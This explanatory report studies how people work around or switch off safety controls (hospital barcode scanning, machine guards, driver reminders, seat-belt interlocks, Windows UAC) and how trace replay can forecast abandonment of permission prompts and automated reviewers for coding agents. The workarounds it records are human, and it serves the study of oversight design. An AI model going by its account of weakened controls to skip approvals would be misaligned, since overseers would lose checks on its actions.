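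Staff had practical reasons for avoiding the bedside scan. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands, or were asleep with the band under the blankets. Some computer carts were too big for the patients' rooms, and batteries failed. Drug barcodes could be unreadable, in some cases because someone had covered them with a label reminding staff to scan. Faults in the technology and in how the hospital organised the work contributed to all 15 types of workaround. Koppel and colleagues found no malicious workarounds, and thought some might benefit patients.

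Nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of the drugs they recorded and 4.2% of the patients. These rates can't be compared directly with the 49–96% of drug alerts that doctors override, because they are shares of all recorded drugs and patients, and most scans produce no alert. In a later year, the same four hospitals logged 23,828 alerts that apparently led nurses to change the drug or the patient, which is about 2,000 a month. In the month that Koppel and colleagues analysed, nurses made about 38,000 overrides. If the two periods were similar, nurses overrode about 95% of alerts.

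In most of these overrides, nurses were getting past a scanning problem rather than ignoring a warning. For 24,620 of the 31,772 drug overrides, they reported only that the barcode would not scan.

Koppel and colleagues did not measure harm to patients, and they caution that override figures do not show how often workarounds happen. The nurses knew that someone was watching, which probably made them follow the rules more closely. The Dutch study *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* tried to avoid this problem at four hospitals with disguised observation, in which staff do not know what the observer is looking for.

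### Defeated machine guards

Factory machines have guards, such as fences, covers and doors, that keep people away from moving parts. Many have a switch that stops the machine when someone opens the guard. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) investigated how often workers in German metalworking firms bypass these protections, and why.

In one study, researchers asked 940 people, about two-thirds of them inspectors or company safety specialists, to estimate the share of machine safeguards that workers had defeated permanently or temporarily. The average answer was almost 37%, though the company safety specialists put it at just under a third. These figures are estimates rather than counts, because a full survey would have meant inspecting about 133,000 firms. Later accounts often leave this out. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), for instance,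 presents the 37% as something the study had shown.

For the second part of DGUV's study, inspectors filled in a detailed questionnaire about 202 defeated machines that they found or heard about during company visits. This sample can't show how common the practice is and probably overrepresents cases that were easy to spot, but it gives better evidence of the reasons. About a quarter of the operators said they could work faster or produce more, and a similar share said they could see the work better. Another 9% said the job could not be done otherwise. Of the machines, 58% dated from 1995 or later, so outdated equipment does not explain the problem. On 30–40% of the machines that workers had altered for automatic running or for setting up, there was no safe way to do the job with the guard working.

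When workers defeated a guard for a particular task, they left it defeated for automatic running in 69% of cases, although almost all the changes were quick to undo. Operators also rated the danger low, at an average of 2.53 on a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), while inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.23. Apfeld and colleagues suggest that people who work long enough without an accident at a machine with a defeated guard come to believe that nothing will ever happen. Twenty-seven accidents and 13 near-accidents had occurred on these machines, although the defeated guards may not have been the only cause.

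In a newer survey of 839 people, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, respondents estimated that workers had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines. Most respondents believed that the practice had declined, but the drop from the earlier 37% does not establish this, because the earlier figure is a share of safeguards in metalworking and the newer one is a share of machines across all industries. For the wood and metal industries alone, the newer estimate was 39.6% of machines.

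### Drivers and attention reminders

Partly automated cars can steer and keep their distance on a motorway, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. A car can't measure attention directly, so a 2020 Tesla Model 3 measured the force on the steering wheel instead. If it detected none for a short time, it showed a reminder, followed by more insistent alarms. As a last resort, it slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of the partial automation for the rest of the trip.

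The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab spent a month studying 14 drivers who were new to partial automation. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that the drivers covered just over 12,000 miles with the system on and received 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. For about half of the warnings, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough for the sensor to detect.

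Between the first week and the fourth, the number of reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while the number that escalated fell by 64%. Drivers also answered the reminders about half a second faster after the first week. But the researchers' cameras showed that in the seconds around each reminder, drivers increasingly looked away from the road, did other things and took both hands off the wheel. They had learned how to stop the alarm from escalating, and some used the time between nudges of the wheel for other activities. If Tesla had looked only at response times and escalations, it might have concluded that the drivers were becoming more attentive.

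A driver who nudges the wheel and goes back to a phone has worked around the reminder, but the steering sensor registers the same movement from a driver who complies by nudging the wheel and then watching the road.

The study had only 14 drivers, so a few people could have had a large effect on the results. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. The study also had no comparison group without reminders, and the drivers might have paid even less attention without them. IIHS says the effect on safety is hard to measure.

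In a companion study with 29 drivers of a Volvo, people ate, groomed themselves or used electronic devices more often with the automation on than when driving unassisted. An earlier IIHS study, *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, found that drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Volvo's system as at the start. Growing trust in the automation could explain both results. The Tesla study is better evidence of a workaround because it tracked how drivers responded to the reminders.

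### When a substitute protects as well as the rule

Kirlappos and colleagues use the term "shadow security" for the measures that office workers devised in place of unworkable rules, because the company's security staff and senior managers usually can't see them. Thirty-seven of the 118 interviewees felt they had to write down passwords for accounts they rarely used, and took some care to protect the paper. Twelve kept working copies of files on their laptops because the connection to the company network was unreliable. Thirteen described using a colleague's account to avoid a long wait for access. One interviewee said a new team member got his own access after about four months, when he was about to leave.

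Whether a substitute is good enough depends on the danger it has to prevent. A password on paper in a locked drawer is as safe from an attacker on the internet as a memorised one, but less safe from someone with a key to the drawer. A shared login is worse, because the company can no longer tell who did what and the password still works for people who have left. One interviewee knew of five or six people who had left the company or changed jobs within it and still had a password.

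A fair comparison also depends on how many people follow the official rule. Suppose that a rule prevents 95% of leaks when employees follow it, but only 40% of them do, and the rest take no precautions. If everyone is equally likely to cause a leak, the rule prevents 38% of leaks. A substitute that prevents only 60% of leaks but that 90% of employees use would prevent 54%, which is more than the official rule prevents in practice. These figures are invented, and a company would rarely know the real ones.

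Employees usually can't make this comparison well. Kirlappos and colleagues warn that homemade measures can create a false sense of security, because staff protect the company only against the risks they understand. The machine operators' low danger ratings suggest the same problem. A substitute is more trustworthy if someone who knows the hazard has assessed it. Some respondents to the newer DGUV survey would tolerate a defeated guard if other protective measures were chosen through a risk assessment.

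A substitute also has to work when people are tired or rushed. The bedside scan was meant to catch a nurse's occasional lapses. A nurse who scans a copied barcode and then asks for the patient's name is still checking identity, but that check fails if the nurse forgets to ask during a busy night shift or the patient can't answer.

People may abandon even a safe workaround if it takes too much effort. One employee carried two laptops, a locked one for everyday work and an unlocked one for installing technical software. Kirlappos and colleagues point out that people who get tired of carrying both may end up doing everything on the less restricted one.

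### How workarounds spread

Many people learn workarounds from colleagues. An employee interviewed by Kirlappos and colleagues said the first trick anyone taught them was how to get a blocked file delivered. Fifty-seven interviewees said they made sense of security messages by discussing them with their manager or colleagues. The three managers in the study had received no security training, and one admitted passing on personal beliefs about security. Each team can then develop its own version of the rules. In the factories, operators had defeated the guard with a colleague in about 30% of cases, and 10% of operators reported strong pressure from colleagues to do it.

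Equipment manufacturers' staff can also set the example. In 19 of the 202 factory cases, the manufacturer's maintenance or installation staff had shown how to defeat the guard. In the newer survey, 21.3% of respondents had known a manufacturer's employees to defeat a guard while setting up or servicing a machine.

Some workarounds spread without anyone teaching them. Every nurse on the ward can scan a barcode on a door frame, and a defeated guard affects everyone who uses the machine. About 5% of the operators in the 2006 study did not know that their machine had been altered. An allow rule in a software team's shared settings could have the same effect, since developers who joined later would never see the prompts it removed.

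Managers often know that guards are being defeated. In almost 60% of the 202 cases, the company tolerated the defeated guard, and in 14% the operators said the company expected it. In the newer survey, 50.7% of respondents knew of a case where a superior had been aware of the practice. Respondents from companies where managers tolerated it estimated that workers had defeated safeguards on 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. They were also about twice as likely to report that a defeated safeguard had led to an accident (36.8% against 17.9%).

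DGUV takes this as evidence that managers have a huge influence. They may well have, but the same respondents supplied both the information about managers and the estimates, and someone who has seen many defeated guards is more likely to know of one that a manager ignored. Small firms also reported more tolerance and more defeated machines. And managers may tolerate a workaround because the machine can't do the job without it, in which case their tolerance is partly a result of bad design.

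### Why compliance logs miss them

A control's log records only the signals the control receives, so it can miss the many workarounds in which people send the expected signal. Koppel and colleagues list the barcode system's logs as a source for only three of their 15 types of workaround. They identified the other 12 by watching nurses, talking to staff and reviewing how the system could fail.

A workaround can even raise recorded compliance while reducing the number of real checks. In a hypothetical ward, nurses give 1,000 doses a week, 100 of them to patients whose wristbands won't scan. The nurses scan the wristbands at the bedside for the other 900 and override the system for the 100, so logged compliance is 90%. Someone then puts copies of all the wristband barcodes on the door frames. The nurses scan the copies for the 100 difficult doses and, because it is quicker, for another 200.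 Logged compliance rises to 100%, but the number of bedside checks falls from 900 to 700.

German accident records had a similar gap, because accident reports did not explicitly list defeated guards and the insurers' statistics had no code for them. A lack of complaints is not reassuring either, because people have little reason to report a concern if their earlier ones seemed to be ignored. Eight of the employees interviewed by Kirlappos and colleagues said the security concerns they reported seemed to go unnoticed.

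Much of the missing information is easy to get by asking. The hospital staff in Koppel's study discussed workarounds routinely in committee meetings, and the companies that sold the systems knew about many of them. Koppel and colleagues still found the logs useful, and used the reasons nurses had entered for their overrides to choose what to observe and whom to interview next.

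## Abandonment: switching a control off for good

A driver who nudges the steering wheel to stop a reminder has to do it again a few minutes later, but switching the reminder off takes only one decision. After that, the car gives no warnings, including the ones the driver would have acted on.

A control can be off for several reasons. Some users turn it off temporarily, perhaps to install a difficult program, while others leave it off permanently. Some never had it on, because the product came with it off or a dealer disconnected it before the sale. The institution that imposed the control can also withdraw it, even from people who were content to keep it. A count of switches that are off on a single day therefore mixes people who have given up on the control with people who have never tried it.

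### The seat-belt interlock

In January 1972, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began requiring new cars to have either automatic crash protection, such as air bags, or a light and buzzer that came on if someone in the front was unbelted. Nearly all carmakers chose the buzzer. Drivers could silence it permanently by leaving the belt buckled behind them. From August 1973, NHTSA therefore required an ignition interlock, which let the engine start only if the people in the front seats had sat down and then fastened their belts.

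At first, many more people buckled up. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), a review of technologies for increasing belt use, describes a count at 138 sites in and around six American cities. In 1974 cars, which had the interlock, 59% of drivers used their belts, compared with 28% in 1973 cars, which had only the light and buzzer.

The effect then faded. *Safety Belt Interlock System Usage Survey* (Westefeld and Phillips, 1976) reports that, in roadside observations in 19 cities, the share of front-seat occupants in 1974 cars wearing both the lap and the shoulder belt fell from 64% in February 1974 to 35% by June 1975. The observers did not follow the same cars over time, so some of the decline may be due to people who bought later in the year and were less keen on belts.

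Many drivers resented being forced to buckle up, and some wrote to Congress. In 1974 Congress prohibited NHTSA from requiring an interlock or a buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. Belt use in 1974 cars had fallen to 40% by that December, so most of the decline happened while the interlock was still standard equipment or just after.

Because the law changed, 1975 cars left the factory with one of three systems. Early ones had the interlock. Then, for a short period, carmakers disconnected it but kept a light and buzzer that continued until the driver buckled up. Cars built after February 1975 had a light and buzzer that stopped after four to eight seconds. Westefeld and Phillips interviewed 3,153 owners and drivers of 1975 cars about the system their car had when new, what remained of it, and whether they wore a belt.

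| System when new | Average time owned | Still intact | No warning left | Driver circumvents it | Driver usually wears a belt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interlock | 10.7 months | 52% | 36% | 12% | 50% |
| Continuous light and buzzer | 9.7 months | 80% | 20% | 16% | 70% |
| 4–8 second light and buzzer | 7.7 months | 96% | 4% | 4% | 33% |
| None | not given | – | – | – | 24% |

In the remaining 12% of interlock cars, the interlock no longer worked but some form of light and buzzer did. Circumventing a system, for instance by buckling the belt behind one's back, was a workaround. Disabling it usually meant unplugging a sensor. Dealers disabled systems about as often as owners did. Among male drivers of 1975 cars, 12% said a dealer had disabled the system and 10% said they had done it themselves.

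#### A failure of safety or of policy?

The interlock had some lasting benefit. In June 1975, 43% of front-seat occupants in 1974 cars wore at least a lap belt, compared with 20% in 1973 cars. The newer cars also had a better belt, which combined the lap and shoulder parts. The better belt probably explains only part of the difference, since just 24% of drivers whose 1975 cars came with no warning system said they wore a belt. But some of them may have chosen those cars because they disliked belts, which would make the interlock look more effective than it was.

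The interlock did less well when compared with the milder systems. Westefeld and Phillips also had roadside observations of some of the drivers they interviewed. Belts were in use by 65% of drivers whose cars came with the continuous light and buzzer, 50% of those with the interlock, and 44% of those with the short warning. That last figure was well above the 33% that the short-warning drivers reported. The interlock's lead over the short warning was 17 percentage points in the interviews but only six in the observations, and a six-point gap could be due to chance in samples of 435 and 192 drivers. Cars with the short warning were also newer when observed, and belt use tended to fall as cars aged.

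The continuous light-and-buzzer system may have worked better because it still let unbelted drivers warm up the engine or move the car in a driveway, which gave them less reason to unplug anything. This is only a possible explanation, because NHTSA did not assign the systems at random and only 326 of the people interviewed had a car that came with the continuous system.

The interlock failed more clearly as a policy. Congress banned requirements for both the interlock and the continuous buzzer, although the later figures suggest the buzzer was the better of the two. The short warning that replaced them had almost no effect in a test on rental cars in Phoenix. Drivers wore lap and shoulder belts in 13.1% of the cars that had it and 12.8% of those with no reminder. Congress did not relax the restrictions until 2012.

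NHTSA had some warning of the trouble. The Transportation Research Board found only one study that the agency had funded before requiring the interlock, and it also used rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 56% of trips with the interlock and about 50% with a reminder alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. A third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car. People are less likely to disable equipment in a car they will return in a few days, so a rental test could measure initial belt use but not how long owners would tolerate the interlock.

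Americans did eventually accept being compelled by law to wear seat belts. Belt use had reached 75% by the time of the Board's review, and the Board credits state laws and well-publicised enforcement with most of the gains in the 1990s. But by then the public had had decades to become convinced that belts were worthwhile, so an interlock introduced later might also have met less resistance.

### Driver-assistance features found on or off

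Researchers can check whether drivers keep the optional safety features in modern cars switched on. Lane-departure systems, for example, warn the driver when the car drifts out of its lane or steer it back. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) reports that almost nine out of ten drivers whose cars had these systems kept them on. Seven out of ten kept on the visual alerts that show when the car is over the speed limit. Only 14% kept audible speed warnings on, according to Autobody News' *More Drivers Embracing ADAS Features Like Lane Departure Prevention, Speed Alerts*. The study covered systems that keep their last setting, so the figures don't include features that switch themselves back on every time the car starts.

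The gap between visual and audible speed warnings suggests that drivers keep features that interrupt them less. However, drivers may not have turned off every sound that was found off. If some cars come with the sound disabled, their drivers may never have heard it. Other drivers may have turned off the sound but kept the visual alert, in which case they moved to a milder control rather than abandoning the warning completely.

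Aimee Cox, who led the study, told Autobody News that newer designs were "a little harder to turn off and a lot less annoying". Either change would raise the share of features left on. A less annoying alert gives drivers less reason to switch it off, while an alert that is harder to turn off stays on for drivers who still dislike it and may ignore it.

A feature may also fail to protect anyone even when most people leave it on. The 4–8 second seat-belt warning stayed on in 96% of cars, probably because it was so easy to ignore. IIHS says lane-departure systems could be relevant to as many as 23% of fatal crashes involving passenger vehicles. How many of those crashes they prevent depends on whether they are on, how well they work and how drivers respond.

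### User Account Control in Windows

Microsoft faced a similar problem with User Account Control (UAC), a feature of Windows Vista. When a program or user tried to change something that affected the whole computer, such as by installing software or turning off the firewall, UAC dimmed the screen and showed a prompt for approval. It was a user-side control, like a coding agent's permission prompts.

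*User Account Control*, by Fathi, the Microsoft vice president responsible for the core of the operating system, reports data from users who agreed to share it. In the first months after Vista's release, these users saw at least one prompt in 50% of sessions, where a session lasted from logging on to logging off or for 24 hours. The share fell to 33% with Service Pack 1, a major update. Over roughly the same time, the number of different programs and tasks that caused prompts fell from 775,312 to 168,149.

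Much of the reduction came from software makers, who rewrote programs that had unnecessarily required full control of the computer. Microsoft also removed some of Windows' own prompts, though those that remained still made up about 40% of the total. Some of the decline would have happened anyway, because people install fewer programs once they have had a computer for a while.

Microsoft's *What Percentage of Consumers Have UAC Enabled on Windows Vista?* (2008) used data from nine million sessions and found that UAC was on in 88% of consumer sessions between October and December 2007, up from 84% earlier. It was a response to a computer magazine's claim that most users turned UAC off almost at once. The data are strong evidence against that claim, although they measure sessions rather than users and leave out anyone who had given up on Vista. A reseller who commented on a later Microsoft post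 mentioned a customer who wanted to switch to Apple because of UAC.

The increase from 84% to 88% fits the idea that fewer prompts lead to less abandonment. But Microsoft did not compare users who saw fewer prompts with similar users who saw more. Fathi also admitted that the switch was hard to find, so some people may have kept UAC on because they did not know how to turn it off.

Fewer prompts did not make people noticeably more selective. Users with administrator accounts approved 89% of prompts in the original Vista and 91% after Service Pack 1. Approval rates are weak evidence about attention, but a Microsoft laboratory study also suggested that people paid little attention to the prompts. Only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they had seen a UAC prompt, and some did not remember seeing one. With redesigned prompts planned for Windows 7, the next version, 83%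 could explain the reason. Clearer wording seems to have improved understanding where reducing the number of prompts had not, although laboratory participants may read more carefully than people at home.

#### More settings in Windows 7

Vista let users keep all the prompts or turn them all off. Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* lists four settings for Windows 7: prompt at every system change, prompt only when a program tries to make a change, do the same without dimming the screen, or never prompt. The second was the default, so users no longer saw a prompt when they changed most Windows settings themselves.

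Before choosing this default, Microsoft gave it to half of a group of test users and the full set of prompts to the other half. DeVaan's *Update on UAC* reports that people found the prompts irritating once they saw more than two in a session. They saw that many in one session in 24 under the new default and one in 6.7 with the full set. The number of computers with malicious software did not differ meaningfully between the groups.

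The comparison is good evidence that the new default irritated people less. It is weaker evidence about safety, because DeVaan gives no group sizes and infections may have been too rare to show a difference. He also doesn't report how many people in either group switched the control off, so we can't tell whether less irritation led to less abandonment.

A later figure does not reliably fill that gap. Computerworld's *Users turning off UAC put their PCs at risk, says Microsoft* reports that on one day, UAC was off on nearly 23% of the computers where Microsoft had found certain kinds of malicious software. These computers were not typical, and the malicious software could have turned UAC off itself. People who commented on DeVaan's post had raised a related concern about the test version of Windows 7, in which a program already running could turn UAC off without a prompt. A record of controls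 found off can therefore include attacks as well as decisions by users.

### Measuring abandonment over time

Snapshots such as "88% of sessions" depend on how long people have had the control. It is better to follow each user from the day they get it and draw a survival curve, which shows the share of users who still have the control on after one month, two months and so on. The curve starts at 100% and falls each time someone switches the control off for good.

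The hazard is the chance that a user who still has the control on at the start of a period gives it up during that period. If 80 users have it on at the start of a month and 16 give up, the hazard for the month is 20%. To remain after three months, a user has to get through each month in turn, so the survival share *S* after *t* months is the product of the monthly chances of staying, where *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on are the hazards:

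*S*(*t*) = (1 − *h*₁) × (1 − *h*₂) × … × (1 − *h*ₜ)

Most studies end while some people still have the control on. Statisticians call these users censored because researchers know how long they kept the control on, but not whether or when they later switched it off. Researchers count censored users among those at risk of switching it off for as long as the study follows them, and leave them out of the calculation after that.

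Suppose a company follows 100 developers from the day each starts using a coding agent with permission prompts. Some switch the prompts off and keep using the agent, and others leave for a different product.

| Month of use | Prompts on at the start | Switched them off | Left the product | Hazard | Still on at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 80 | 8 | 8 | 20% | 64% |
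| 3 | 40 | 4 | 4 | 20% | 51% |

After two months, 64 developers still had the prompts on. But 24 of them had joined late, and the study ended before their third month, so only 40 could be followed through that month. An estimated 49% of developers abandon the prompts within three months. Leaving out the 24 late joiners would give 44 abandonments among 76 people, or 58%, which is too high. Assuming that all 24 would have kept the prompts on through the third month would give 44%, which is too low.

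A snapshot on the last day would be less accurate because it would omit the 22 developers who left. Of the 78 remaining users, 22 have switched the prompts off, so the company would report that 28% had abandoned them. Microsoft's figure for Vista has the same weakness, although the number of people who left because of UAC is unknown.

The estimate of 49% counts every departure as abandonment. If all 22 developers who left did so because of price, the company should treat them as censored when they leave. The hazard would then be 10% a month, and 27% of developers would switch the prompts off within three months, close to the figure from the snapshot. A company that doesn't know why people left can report the two estimates as lower and upper limits. Asking people why they are leaving when they close their accounts would narrow the range.

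The same arithmetic allows a rough comparison of the seat-belt systems, even though people had owned the cars for different lengths of time. If people disabled each system at a steady rate, the share still intact implies a hazard of about 5.9% a month for the interlock, 2.3% for the continuous light and buzzer, and 0.5% for the short warning. The real rates were probably not steady, because dealers did much of the disconnecting and may have done it when they sold the car. The hazard would then have been high at first and lower afterwards.

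The hazard can fall even if nobody is getting used to the control, because the users most likely to give up leave first. Suppose half of a group gives up at a rate of 40% a month and the other half at 5%. The hazard for the whole group is 22.5% in the first month, 18.5% in the second and 15% in the third, although neither half's rate has changed. Separate survival curves for different kinds of users, such as heavy and light users, can show whether this is happening.

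Researchers also have to decide what counts as giving up. Counting a developer who turns on bypass mode for an afternoon would exaggerate abandonment. One solution is to count only controls that stay off for a set time, such as 30 days, and to record shorter breaks separately. People who never had the control on should also be reported separately, since they have no starting date. When an institution withdraws a control, such as when a company turns off prompts for all its staff, users who still had it on are censored that day, meaning their records end without counting as abandonment. But if the company acted because many of them were about to give up, the survival curve will make the control look more tolerable than it was.

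The time before someone abandons a control can be measured in interruptions instead of months. A developer who gets 200 prompts a week may switch a control off sooner than one who gets ten, but both may do so after about the same number of prompts. If so, a hazard per prompt will describe them better than a hazard per month. Designers can then estimate abandonment before they release a control by replaying past activity, counting the prompts it would have triggered, and applying the hazard per prompt.

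## Trace replay: estimating abandonment from recorded activity

A company that plans a new safety control usually has time-ordered records, called traces, of what its users, programs or agents have done. In trace replay, the company runs the proposed control over these traces and notes each point at which the control would have acted. The replay interrupts nobody, so the company can compare many versions of a control and drop the ones that would have prompted people too often.

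Replay measures prompt burden, which is the number of interruptions a control would cause per session, user or unit of work. It does not measure abandonment, because the people in the old traces never saw the new prompts. Forecasting how many of them would have switched the control off also requires an estimate of how people respond to each interruption, and that estimate has to come from people who use a working control.

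### From traces to a count of prompts

The traces have to contain the information the control uses to decide. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested five rules that let an agent take a risky action, such as a deletion or payment, only after an approval. They ran the rules over recorded runs from AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents handle banking, travel bookings and office messages, sometimes under attack. AgentDojo's traces contain no approvals, so the rules fired on every action of a risky type, including in 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%, 95% confidence interval 22.0% to 37.8%). In one run from another dataset, the agent confirmed a deletion before carrying it out, and the rule did not fire.

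These traces also lack timestamps for individual actions, so a replay can't show whether forty prompts would have arrived within ten minutes or over a week.

The traces should also cover the kinds of work people will do with the control on. The same rules fired in 79.2% of AgentDojo's harmless banking runs but in 11.1% of its harmless travel runs. A company that collected all its traces from one team could badly misjudge the burden on another.

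The next step is to run the control over each trace in order, keeping track of anything that would affect later prompts. For example, if users can click "don't ask again", the analyst has to assume an answer to the first prompt and leave out the repeats.

The company then counts the interruptions. Kekatos and colleagues counted a run once, no matter how many times the rules fired in it. That is a good way to estimate how many jobs a control would interfere with, but to forecast abandonment, the company needs the number of prompts each user would have seen.

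People who understand the hazard then label which prompts were warranted, preferably without knowing how the user answered. The labels matter because users may tolerate a justified interruption more readily than a false alarm, and because removing a warranted prompt also removes protection. Labelling takes a lot of work because danger is rare. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 2,000 will contain only about two.

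### From prompts to a forecast

The last two steps are to apply a model of how people respond and to report how uncertain the result is. The simplest model assumes that the hazard *h* is the same at every prompt. A user then keeps the control on through *K* prompts with probability (1 − *h*)^*K*, so the probability of abandonment is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*K*

OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by the company's coding agent, Codex, in internal use. Codex carried out 9,280 of them within its sandbox, where it needed no approval. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. OpenAI instead sent them to an automated reviewer, a model that approves or blocks proposed actions in place of the user. The reviewer approved 713 and blocked seven.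 Codex found a safer method for four of the blocked actions, and the other three reached the user.

The snapshot does not show how many sessions or users produced the 10,000 actions, so any forecast needs assumptions. Suppose a session contains 100 actions and a developer runs 20 sessions. With manual approval, the developer would see 144 prompts. The chance of abandonment would be about 13% if *h* is 0.1%, and about 51% if *h* is 0.5%. With the automated reviewer, the developer would see 0.6 prompts on average, and the chance would be 0.06% at the lower value of *h* and 0.3% at the higher.

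The table shows how the forecast for manual approval changes with the assumptions. All the session sizes and hazards are invented.

| Actions per session | Prompts in 20 sessions | Abandonment if *h* = 0.1% | Abandonment if *h* = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72 | 7% | 30% |
| 100 | 144 | 13% | 51% |
| 200 | 288 | 25% | 76% |

Doubling either the hazard *h* or the number of prompts nearly doubles a small forecast. A company can read the length of its sessions from its own logs, but no published estimate of *h* for permission prompts seems to exist, so most of the uncertainty comes from the hazard.

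Replay is more reliable for ranking two designs than for forecasting how many users either will lose. In this example, manual approval loses far more developers than the automated reviewer at either hazard. The ranking would hold unless people reacted very differently to the two kinds of prompt. For example, a developer who sees one prompt after weeks without any may read it more carefully or find it more annoying.

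#### Estimating the hazard

A company can estimate *h* from a pilot by dividing the number of users who gave up by the total number of prompts all users saw while the control was on. If users see 5,000 prompts and five users switch the control off, the estimate is 0.1%. With only five events, though, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03% to 0.23%. Over 144 prompts, that range gives a forecast of between 5% and 29% of users giving up. Even if nobody in the pilot switched the control off, *h* could plausibly be as high as 0.06%, and the forecast as high as 8%.

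Figures from other controls can provide a rough check. The seat-belt interlock's hazard of roughly 5.9% a month is about 0.06% per start, if owners started their cars 100 times a month. The hazard per interruption would have been higher, because the interlock did not interrupt drivers who had already buckled up. This comparison is a weak basis for predicting how developers will behave, but it suggests that a hazard of 0.1% is not absurd.

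The forecast should be calculated for each user and then averaged, because a forecast based on the average number of prompts is too high when some users see more prompts than others. If half of the developers see 44 prompts and the other half see 244, the average is still 144. At a hazard of 0.5% per prompt, 20% of the first group and 71% of the second would give up, or 45% overall, whereas a forecast based on the average would be 51%. Differences in patience have a similar effect.

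The share of users who give up also differs from the share of sessions without protection. If each developer saw 144 prompts over 20 sessions, with a hazard of 0.5% per prompt, about half of the developers would abandon the prompts by the end. Only about 28% of sessions would start with the prompts off, because many developers would give up late.

To calculate a margin of error, the company should resample whole users rather than single prompts, because a thousand prompts from ten developers provide much less evidence about people's patience than a thousand from 200 developers.

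### Replay in news recommendation

Replay has been used for longer in news recommendation, where researchers worked out when it gives correct answers. In *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) wanted to test programs for choosing stories on Yahoo's front page without trying each program on real visitors. Yahoo's logs recorded whether a visitor clicked on the displayed story, but not whether the same visitor would have clicked on a different one.

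The method goes through the log visit by visit and checks which story the new program would have chosen. If that is the story the visitor saw, the method keeps the visit and counts any click. Otherwise it discards the visit.

This works if the website chose its stories at random. Suppose it had shown football stories only to football fans. A new program that chose football for everyone would match the log only on visits by fans, so its click rate would look misleadingly high. With random choices, every visit has the same chance of matching, so the matching visits are a fair sample. Li and colleagues prove that the estimate is then unbiased, and report that it agreed well with live tests at Yahoo. But the method needs a lot of data. With 20 stories to choose from, it takes about 200,000 logged visits to keep 10,000.

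The proof assumes that conditions stay the same over time, but most news stories attract fewer clicks as they age and disappear within two days. Because replay discards most visits, a program that learns from clicks has far fewer visits to learn from before the stories change. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) calls this problem "time acceleration" and suggests it helped a simple program, which ignored differences between visitors, win a competition based on Yahoo's data.

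A company can count prompts without random logging, because the control either fires on a recorded action or doesn't. Randomness matters when the company uses the logs to predict how people will respond. Developers who choose strict settings may be unusually patient, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what everyone else would do with the same settings.

A company could show prompts for a random selection of actions and use Li's method to estimate the approval rate under a different control. Abandonment is harder to estimate this way because a developer's reaction to the hundredth prompt may depend on the previous 99, whereas Li and colleagues could treat each visit as independent. The company would have to find users whose whole history of prompts matched what the new control would have shown. With only ten random choices per user about whether to prompt, about one user in 1,024 would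 match by chance. It is more practical to randomly assign each user to one of several controls with different numbers of prompts and count how many users give up under each.

### Replaying permission requests on phones

Research on Android phones is more relevant to safety prompts. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) lent modified phones to 36 people for a week. The phones logged 27 million app requests for protected resources, such as location and text messages.

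The researchers used the logs to assess an earlier proposal that phones should ask for confirmation when an app uses any of 12 sensitive permissions. They report that apps used these permissions 213 times an hour per person, which matches the 5,111 requests a day that exposed personal data. The total, including requests that only checked something like whether Wi-Fi was on, was 11,598 a day, or about 483 an hour.

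The burden is high enough that a designer can reject the proposal without knowing much about users. Even if each prompt had only a 0.01% chance of making a user give up, 5,111 prompts would lead 40% of users to give up on the first day.

To find out which requests people objected to, Wijesekera and colleagues showed participants screenshots from their week and asked whether they would have blocked what the app was doing at the time. Participants said they would have blocked 149 of 423 requests, or 35%. In 79 of these cases, they thought the app did not need the information to do its job. The researchers had considered asking during the week but feared the questions would draw attention to security and change how people used their phones.

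*The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2017) did question people during normal phone use. It followed 131 people for 32 days on average. About once a day, the phone asked whether the person would have allowed a request that an app had just made, and the study collected 4,224 answers.

The researchers then simulated different prompting policies on these answers. For example, a policy that asks once per app applies the user's first answer about an app to all later requests from that app. The researchers compared that first answer with the user's later ones to see how often the policy would have made the decision the user wanted.

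| When the phone asks | Prompts per person during the study | Median agreement with the user's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Only when the user installs an app | 0 | 25.0% |
| Once for apps in view and once for hidden apps | 2.0 | 81.5% |
| Once per type of permission | 3.8 | 82.1% |
| Once per app | 9.1 | 83.3% |
| Once per app and type of permission (Android's policy at the time) | 12.3 | 84.6% |
| As above, but separately for apps in view and hidden apps | 15.8 | 83.3% |

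Agreement was almost the same with two prompts per person as with twelve. Without replay, a designer would have needed a separate live trial of each policy to learn this, because counting prompts alone would not have shown it.

Participants said they would deny 60% of requests, but their answers had no effect on the phone, so the app kept working. They might have allowed many more if a denial had broken a feature they wanted.

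How often a policy matches users' answers also depends on how carefully people answer. Wijesekera and colleagues found that 53% of participants allowed or denied nearly everything. Android's policy matched 93.3% of these people's answers and 64.5% of everyone else's. Someone who always gives the same answer is easy to predict, so a policy can score well on people who paid little attention to the questions.

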